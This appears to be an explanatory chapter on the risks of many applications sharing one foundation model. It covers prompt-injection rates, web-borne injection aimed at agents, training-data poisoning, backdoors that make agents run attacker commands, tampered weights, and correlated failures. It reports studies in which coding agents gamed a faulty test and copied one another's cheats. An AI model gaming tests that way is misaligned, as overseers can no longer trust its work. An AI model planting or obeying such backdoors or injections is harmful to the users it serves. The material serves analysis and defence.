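The Opus 4.6 results show that one model can be safe in one application and easy to hijack in another. The two settings probably differed in more than the available actions, since an agent that operates a screen also takes in different material. WorkOS, which sells software for managing access to applications, concludes from the results that prompt injection depends on the setting and not on the model, but models differ too. VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 50.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview in the browser test without safeguards.

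Later models did much better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

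OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the tests used different attacks and measured success differently. The first is an average over single queries, while the second is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario.

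Even the better figure could still allow harm when many applications share the model. If an attacker got hostile text into 10,000 sessions and Astra failed in 0.21% of them, the attack would succeed 21 times. Ordinary attacks are probably weaker than the ones OpenAI used, which would lower the number, but attackers can also choose the text that works best.

Instructions can also reach an agent from other agents. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in a setting with a simulated message board, where posts urged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use.

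These improvements are large, and suppliers achieved them partly by training models against automated attackers, but they don't show that the remaining risk is small in every application. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to hijack one assistant failed. If those attempts were a random sample of all future ones, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% would succeed. But a future attacker may use a better method, which is why Willison still advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

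### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have begun to target agents on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The text is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show whether any agent paid. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These tools could let people carry out attacks without devising their own.

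Security researchers also keep finding weaknesses in commercial products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one method was planting false material in an agent's memory. Constantin traces all four attacks to the same flaw. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

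Test results and news reports of this kind cover different things. A system card gives the success rate of chosen attacks on one model in a few settings. Customers may run older models, leave out safeguards or connect tools that the supplier never tested, so attacks can still succeed on applications already in use even if the success rate against the newest model is low.

### Whether task-specific models were any safer

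Task-specific models were easy to fool as well. Spammers evaded filters long before foundation models existed, and researchers showed more than a decade ago that tiny changes to an image could mislead a classifier. Attacks could also transfer between models that shared no weights. In Huang and colleagues' comparisons, a pattern designed for ordinary image classifiers removed 50.8% of the CLIP encoders' accuracy, while the best earlier method designed for CLIP removed 51.6%.

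Consolidation changes what an attacker can gain from an input that works. The objection is right that it did not create adversarial examples or make transfer possible, and the employer's old filter was not necessarily more accurate or robust on any single message.

An attacker will find a method worth developing if

N × p × v > C

where N is the number of applications the attacker can reach, p is the chance of success at each, v is the value of one success and C is the cost of developing the attack. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop, succeeds 1% of the time and earns $500 per success. It pays only if the attacker can reach more than 10,000 applications. An attack on one company's private spam filter would never recover that cost, but one that works on a popular foundation model might.

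This calculation treats p as the same for every application, although applications of one model differ in their prompts, tools and safeguards. The results for Opus 4.6 show that these differences can matter a great deal. An attacker may have to adapt an attack for each type of application, which raises C. The template from the 2025 contest shows that this extra work is sometimes small, however. A supplier that discovers a widely used attack can also train its model to resist it.

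In hiring, people who lack the skill to devise an attack can still copy one. Applicants once added keywords to their CVs to get past screening software, but a keyword that helped at one company might not help at another. If many employers use the same model, one person can publish a hidden instruction that works on it, and thousands of applicants can paste it into their CVs without understanding why it works. Honest applicants would then lose places to those who copied it.

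The harm from a successful attack still depends on what each builder lets the application do. If the employer uses a foundation model to label messages as spam or not spam and accepts no other output, an attacker can cause a wrong label, as with the old filter. If the same model can read the personnel files and send mail, the same hostile message might expose everyone's salary.

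## Attacks on the data, weights and supply of a shared model

Someone who tampers with a foundation model, or with the text it learns from, can affect the bank, the hospital and the employer together, whereas hiding an instruction in a CV attacks one application at a time. Schneider (2022) points out in *Foundation models in brief* that many applications may use a few models, trained on a few datasets by a few organisations. A problem with a model, a dataset or an organisation can therefore spread, though not equally far in each case.

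Security specialists commonly sort attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means only the right people can read information. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered data or a system. Availability means a system works when people need it.

| Point in the chain | Property most at risk | What one compromise can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Integrity | Every model whose developer collects the text |
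| The supplier's weights | Integrity, confidentiality | Every application of that model |
| A repackaged copy of public weights | Integrity | Applications built from that copy |
| Training data written by another model | Integrity | Models trained on it, above all those with the same base |
| The supplier's service | Availability, confidentiality | Every application that calls it |

### Training on text that anyone can write

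Poisoning means putting harmful material into a model's training data. Few outsiders could alter the loan records used to train the bank's old classifier, but a foundation model learns largely from the public web, where anyone can write.

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders could realistically poison web-scale training data. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

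Graf and colleagues examined a much wider opening, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment placed on a randomly chosen web page would end up in training data:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. The true rate is probably lower, because the first factor counts every page with comments, and some sites moderate comments or require an account. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them. They also found that text in automatically placed advertisements, another kind of content outsiders can put on a page, does not reach training data.

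### Why a fixed number matters more than a percentage

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the testers don't know the trigger.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested the assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

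The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount for its size, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If success had depended on that percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the larger model. Controlling 0.1% of its data would have taken about 155,000 documents.

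Developers therefore can't count on more clean text to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. More web text also gives attackers more places to put their documents. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attack needed.

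However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and it would be more a nuisance than a disaster. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty was already getting chosen text into the training data, and that the defender has the advantage of inspecting the data after the attacker has acted. The threshold of 250 is also not universal, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning changes with a model's size and how far its training has progressed.

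### Whether later training removes the poison

After pretraining, suppliers train a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools before they sell it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive those stages, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives later training. This backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all the later training data were clean. The table gives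 the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded with the more effective of two kinds of trigger.

| Model size | Success after all later training |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% |

With the other kind of trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command and did about as well as clean models on ability tests. A supplier that ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

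The study does not show that 250 documents could hijack an agent. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but they trained only one model that way and used the weaker kind of trigger. All three model sizes also read the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training data grow. The attack's greater success on larger models is more worrying, because commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters.

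Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for another kind of poison, which made models favour one company over a competitor. Clean instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in one with 709 million. The two results may be compatible. A preference can influence ordinary answers, so ordinary training may change it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. The yellow square that Salman and colleagues planted survived adaptation for much the same reason.

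### Tampered weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model and publish the weights for others to adapt. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), by Kurita and colleagues, showed that such a backdoor could survive fine-tuning. The best method succeeded up to 100% of the time, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's fine-tuning data.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the builder's private instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from clean weights, so a builder could not have detected the backdoor from the model's accuracy.

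*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that later fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find that a backdoor may be more likely to survive if it is strong at the start and compatible with the changes that ordinary training makes to the weights. They also show that an attacker can use this knowledge to make a backdoor more durable before releasing the model. A developer who fine-tunes a model from an untrusted source should therefore not assume that fine-tuning has removed any backdoors.

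A reputable developer's model can also become unsafe after release, because third parties often repackage public models, for instance to run on cheaper hardware, and may alter more than the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes backdoors in the chat template, a small file that arranges messages before the model processes them. Automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing such models, did not detect these backdoors, and users often treat a high download count as a sign of safety. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that no standard method exists for checking a model's integrity across platforms, and cites work that removed an open model's safety training for less than $200.

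A tampered copy harms only its users, whereas a fault in the original can affect everyone who uses the model. Builders who use closed models avoid the risk of a bad copy, but they can't inspect the weights for a backdoor and have to trust that the supplier has checked.

### Traits that pass between models through generated data

Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

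van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the sequences, starting from the same base model. For several animals, the student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. Preferences for politicians passed on even more strongly. In one Qwen model, the share of answers naming Donald Trump rose from about 0.06% to 78%.

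A toy example shows how numbers could carry a preference. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. It uses a + b to continue number sequences, and b alone sets its preference for owls. Raising the teacher's b by 1 strengthens that preference and also raises its number outputs by 1. A student with the original weights then trains to match those numbers. Training raises a and b by 0.5 each, so the student gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls, even though its training data never mentions them. If the model used unrelated weights for numbers and owls, the same training would leave its preference for owls unchanged.

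The example and Cloud and colleagues' theory both suggest that a shared base should matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it matters a great deal for number data but is not necessary. A student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, and in 19% when the two had started from different weights and read their training data in a different order. Among those runs, the median increase in preference was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 for different ones. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage.

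Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a Ministral model, and for some animals the student became less likely to name the target animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and usually disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new tasks and presents a method that can detect and prevent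 it without harming performance on the task.

Most of these traits are harmless preferences that researchers deliberately gave to fairly small models. Still, number sequences that pass every filter can carry a preference, which is a reason not to rely on reading the data. If the bank and the employer only prompt their model, neither trains a student model, so the concern applies mainly to suppliers. A supplier that distils its largest model into several cheaper ones could pass an unnoticed trait to all of them.

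### Memorised data and copied applications

Language models can memorise passages from their training data, and an application that writes free text can repeat anything the shared model has memorised. The bank's old classifier returned only a decision, so it revealed little about any one loan record.

Suppose the supplier's training data included a page of private phone numbers. Someone might extract them through a hospital's assistant, an employer's assistant or a public chatbot. Deleting the page from the web would not remove the numbers from the model's weights. Each application's owner can filter outputs, but the attacker needs only one filter to fail. If ten applications each have a filter that independently blocks the attempt 90% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

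Tampering with a base model can increase the risk to a customer's fine-tuning data, which should be exposed only through that customer's own application. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) cites earlier attacks that used malicious pretrained weights to make models leak data from later training, and shows that the code supplied with a model can be used to steal secrets in the same way. Training on the customer's own computers is therefore not enough to protect the data if the model came from an untrusted source.

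Prompting keeps customers' records out of the weights but sends them to the supplier. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) that it kept customer data from its Fable model for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This may well make the model safer, but a single breach at the supplier could expose a month of records from banks, hospitals and employers that use the model.

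A competitor may want to copy the application itself. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that people can build a substitute for a model by querying it and learning from the answers. This is easier when the application is built on public weights, because the competitor already has most of it. Suppose the bank froze a public model that produces 1,000 features and trained a top layer with 1,000 weights and one constant. Someone who recognises the base model has only those 1,001 numbers left to find. If the bank returned exact scores, 1,001 sufficiently varied queries would be enough in principle. Copying would take many more queries if the bank returned only yes or no, or had fine-tuned the whole model.

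### A withdrawal by government order

An application can stop working because it loses access to its model, even if the model's weights and the computers that run them are fine. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

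The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the withdrawal the same day, whereas OpenAI normally gives months of notice before a planned retirement. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers had been without the models for almost three weeks.

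Anthropic believed the government issued the order because of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that this did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The government's letter did not give details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Either way, customers who had never misused the model lost access to it because of a suspected weakness. If each company had used its own task-specific model, an order about one company's classifier would have left the others running.

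The withdrawal did not affect Anthropic's other models, so a customer could keep working if its application worked well enough on one of them. An organisation that runs public weights on its own computers is less exposed because no supplier can switch off its copy, but the supplier also can't repair that copy or recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Outages that affect several suppliers

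Hosting can fail even when every model is sound and legal to use. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all gone down on the same day, and attributed this to cloud infrastructure the three companies shared. The account comes from a newsletter, not from the companies or their hosts, so its explanation is less certain than the reason for the June withdrawal.

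If the explanation is right, the three services failed together even though they run different models from rival companies. Counting the models in use would not have revealed that risk. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time. Both would be down at once for about 53 minutes a year if their outages were independent, but for about 44 hours a year if half of each supplier's downtime came from a cloud service they share.

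A poisoned model is harder to notice than an outage. It keeps answering, usually correctly, so the bank may go on relying on it for months. During an outage, the bank's application stops answering, and its staff know they have to decide loans some other way.

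## When a backup or a check relies on the same model

An outage does little harm if a backup takes over, and a wrong answer does little harm if a second system catches it in time. This redundancy protects people only if the second system tends to keep working when the first one fails.

Suppose the hospital's application misses 5% of urgent referral letters. The hospital adds a second step that rereads every letter the first step marked as routine, and this step also misses 5% of urgent letters. If the two steps err independently, 0.25% of urgent letters (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. But if the second step uses the same model with a slightly different prompt, it will miss many of the same letters as the first.

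### The common-cause formula

In a common-cause failure, one underlying fault defeats several components at once. Let p be the miss rate of each check, and b the share of its misses that have a common cause and so defeat both checks. Then

P(both miss) ≈ b·p + ((1 − b)·p)²

The first term covers misses with a common cause, and the second covers letters that both checks miss for separate reasons. The table uses p = 5% and assumes that a common cause would make a third check miss the letter too.

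| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Out of 10,000 urgent letters, two independent checks would miss 25, and two checks with b = 0.5 would miss about 256. Adding a third check of the same kind would catch only about six more. A better model would help far more, since halving p to 2.5% would cut the number missed by two checks to about 127.

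The hospital can estimate b. Suppose its doctors pick out 1,000 urgent letters, and each step misses 50 of them, including 20 that both miss. If the misses were independent, the steps would share only two or three. Setting the joint miss rate in the formula to 2% gives a b of about 0.38. This shows how little the second step is adding, but it doesn't prove that the shared model is the cause, because some letters are so badly written that they would mislead any reader.

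### The argument about catastrophic failure

Bommasani and colleagues applied similar reasoning to whole societies in 2021. They warned that a foundation model's errors under new conditions could be catastrophic if the model helped to run weapons or critical infrastructure, or if much of the economy depended on it. They thought the danger was greater than with other kinds of AI because one model might serve several critical functions and also their failsafes, the systems meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

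1. Several critical functions use the same foundation model.
2. Their failsafes use it too.
3. The model has a weakness that some unusual condition exposes.
4. Adaptation leaves that weakness in place in all these applications.
5. The condition reaches the functions and their failsafes at about the same time.
6. Nobody can step in before the damage becomes catastrophic.

The third premise is well established, since researchers keep finding such weaknesses in every kind of foundation model. The fourth has partial support. Altered images that misled CLIP also misled more than 20 applications built on it, but some biases disappeared when developers fine-tuned on data that contradicted those biases.

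The first premise is established only for ordinary business uses. Surveys of commercial agents show that most rely on a few model families, but they provide little evidence about power grids or weapons. The second premise is plausible because developers already use language models to check other language models, although using one as the only failsafe on a power station would go well beyond that.

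The fifth premise needs more attention than it usually gets. If a model misreads a rare abbreviation, the applications built on it will fail on scattered days, whenever the abbreviation turns up. They will fail together only if something affects them all at once, such as a withdrawal like Anthropic's in June 2026, a coordinated attack, or a sudden change in the world that the model's training data did not cover. The sixth premise is conjecture, and it depends heavily on what other backups and checks are in place, since some, such as a mechanical pressure valve, don't share a language model's blind spots.

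The conclusion is therefore conditional, as Bommasani and colleagues presented it. Building a system whose failsafes rely on the same model as the rest of the system could be disastrous, but an organisation can avoid much of the danger by keeping the model out of its failsafes.

### Models that grade other models

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect this practice, using the two leaderboards on which they had measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Their judges were the most accurate models from each company or, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, from each architecture. They used each judge's answers as the answer key, graded the other models against it, and compared the resulting scores with the models' true accuracy.

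Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It underrated models that were more accurate, because it marked a correct answer wrong whenever it had got the question wrong itself. The amount by which a judge overrates a model is

inflation = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(only the model being graded is right)

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and the model it grades is right on 60%. Both are right on 55%, only the graded model is right on 5%, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, so it rejects the 5% that only the graded model gets right and accepts any wrong answer the two share. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions both get wrong, these errors cancel and the graded model scores 60%, its true accuracy. If they do so on 60% of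 those questions, the average for pairs of models on the Helm leaderboard, it scores 64%. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors, and at that rate the graded model would score almost 70%.

In practice a judge usually receives some explanation with the answer, and a good argument may lead it to accept an answer it would not have chosen. The experiment leaves out these explanations, so it may exaggerate the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers, since the size of the error depends on both.

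They also describe work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a different measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gave to each possible answer. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that similarity biases models' judgements of one another.

If that trend continues, b will rise as p falls. Suppose better models cut each check's miss rate from 5% to 2%, while the share of misses with a common cause grows from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance that both checks miss falls from 2.6% to 1.6%. The patients are better off, but the second check now adds little, lowering the miss rate only from 2% to 1.6%. It is uncertain how much of the trend reflects shared flaws, because the questions that accurate models still get wrong are mostly hard ones.

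### Three forecasters with similar errors

Averaging several forecasts is another kind of redundancy, because one forecaster's error can cancel out another's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether errors cancel out in this way across models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

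The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 when Spiro removed the 154 questions on which this seemed likely.

For k equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

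k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 3 and r = 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, the most that any number of such models could reach. Spiro also cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would count as 2.1 independent forecasters.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the range for people comes from a different study and some correlation is unavoidable with this measure. If two people both correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical, though neither has made a mistake. But luck is unlikely to explain all of the correlation between the models' errors. The Metaculus community's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084 on these questions, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, which suggests that many of the models' errors were avoidable.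 All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had passed to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, community forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts (r = 0.20). They also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

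This is weak evidence that the errors don't spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they may be the people least likely to copy a chatbot. Spiro thinks an adequate test would need about 500 questions.

A further result suggests that the influence ran mostly the other way, from people to models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters had overestimated the same kinds of event as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. The evidence is thin because it covers only five areas. The correlation fell to −0.28 after ChatGPT, but chance could easily have produced that change. If this explanation is right, a human reviewer is not a fully independent check on a model either. A doctor who learned from the same textbooks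 the model was trained on may find the same wrong diagnosis convincing.

### When agents copy one another

Systems can also fail together through contagion, where one failure causes the next. Contagion needs some channel between agents, so separating them stops it. Separation does not protect against a common cause, such as a shared weakness, because a common cause acts on each agent separately and can make both fail even if they never communicate.

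Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that write code. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the answer needed to pass.

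Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even a low rate of cheating can start this process in a large team. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. The others may then copy that agent.

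Some of the cheating in the same experiments also had a common cause. In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The final number of cheats therefore combines two problems with different remedies, because changing the instructions deals with the common cause, while changing what agents can see deals with copying.

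Models differed greatly in how readily they copied accepted cheats. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it contained one, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore need not spread among agents that share a model, but if they all use a model that copies readily, none of them is likely to resist.

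Vaid also tested a reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although by the common-cause argument it should have been a poor check. A model that tends to do something wrong can still recognise it as wrong when asked to look for it. The reviewer also had an easier job than Kim and colleagues' judges, which had to know the right answer to mark one correctly. So a second call to the same model may well catch the hospital's application skipping a step, but it is less likely to catch a misread abbreviation if it would misread it too.

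However, the reviewer's success did not protect the team. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw a reviewed cheat went on to cheat. They may have learned the method from that code, even though it was labeled as having failed. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

Cheating also spread without any labels. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and others that were honest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, but it reached 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. In the smaller teams, the effect of a warning depended on its timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if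 the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted.

None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that saw an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates don't show how often this happens in real work. A fixed program flagged suspicious submissions, and Vaid then used language models to confirm which ones were cheats.

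### Why an insurer worries about separate suppliers

*The AI resilience challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, questions whether a company can avoid common causes of failure by buying from several suppliers. According to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), the report's main finding is that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries.

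According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes two ways that AI systems can fail together. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that systems with no shared provider fail in similar ways because they use similar data, designs or decision logic. Correlation is harder to notice because every system stays online. It might first appear as a pattern of complaints or lawsuits against unrelated companies.

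Zurich has a direct financial interest in the question. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that insurers rely partly on losses being independent, and that one AI weakness could bring simultaneous claims from customers in different markets. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. Its expected payout is $1 million whether or not the claims are independent. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than five is about 1 in 1,900, so reserves of $5 million are nearly always enough. If one shared fault causes all the claims, the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance of owing $100 million.

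That interest gives Zurich a good reason to study the problem carefully, but it may also affect which conclusions the company favors. Evidence of large shared risks can justify higher premiums and more exclusions. The report suggests that the largest losses may need schemes that combine public and private money, like those some countries have for terrorism and natural disasters. Such schemes would relieve insurers of part of the risk.

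The report's evidence is expert opinion, drawn from interviews with 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives. The researchers did not measure how often AI systems fail together or the resulting losses. Their example of a shared dependency is the 2024 IT outage, in which a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices. AI was not directly involved in that outage.

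Economists outside the insurance industry have raised a similar concern. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists "model uniformity" among five features of AI that could amplify risks in the financial system, along with excessive trust in AI and its speed. The three could reinforce one another. If several banks' models and checking systems all misjudge the same asset, the banks might all sell it before anyone with a different view has looked at the numbers.

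## Securing the shared model once for all its applications

A shared model can be a security choke point as well as a single point of failure. The argument for defending it once, on behalf of the bank, the hospital and the employer, runs as follows:

1. The supplier can put more effort into defending a shared model than the owner of any one application could afford.
2. The defence survives adaptation.
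3. So every application gains.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that applications could inherit a shared model's resistance to adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The assumption that this resistance survives adaptation needs the most testing, because adaptation is meant to change how a model behaves.

### Robust features on new tasks

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. The developer repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it to give the right answers on the altered inputs. This can take ten times as long as ordinary training and works poorly on small datasets, so most builders would rather start from a model already trained this way than repeat the training themselves.

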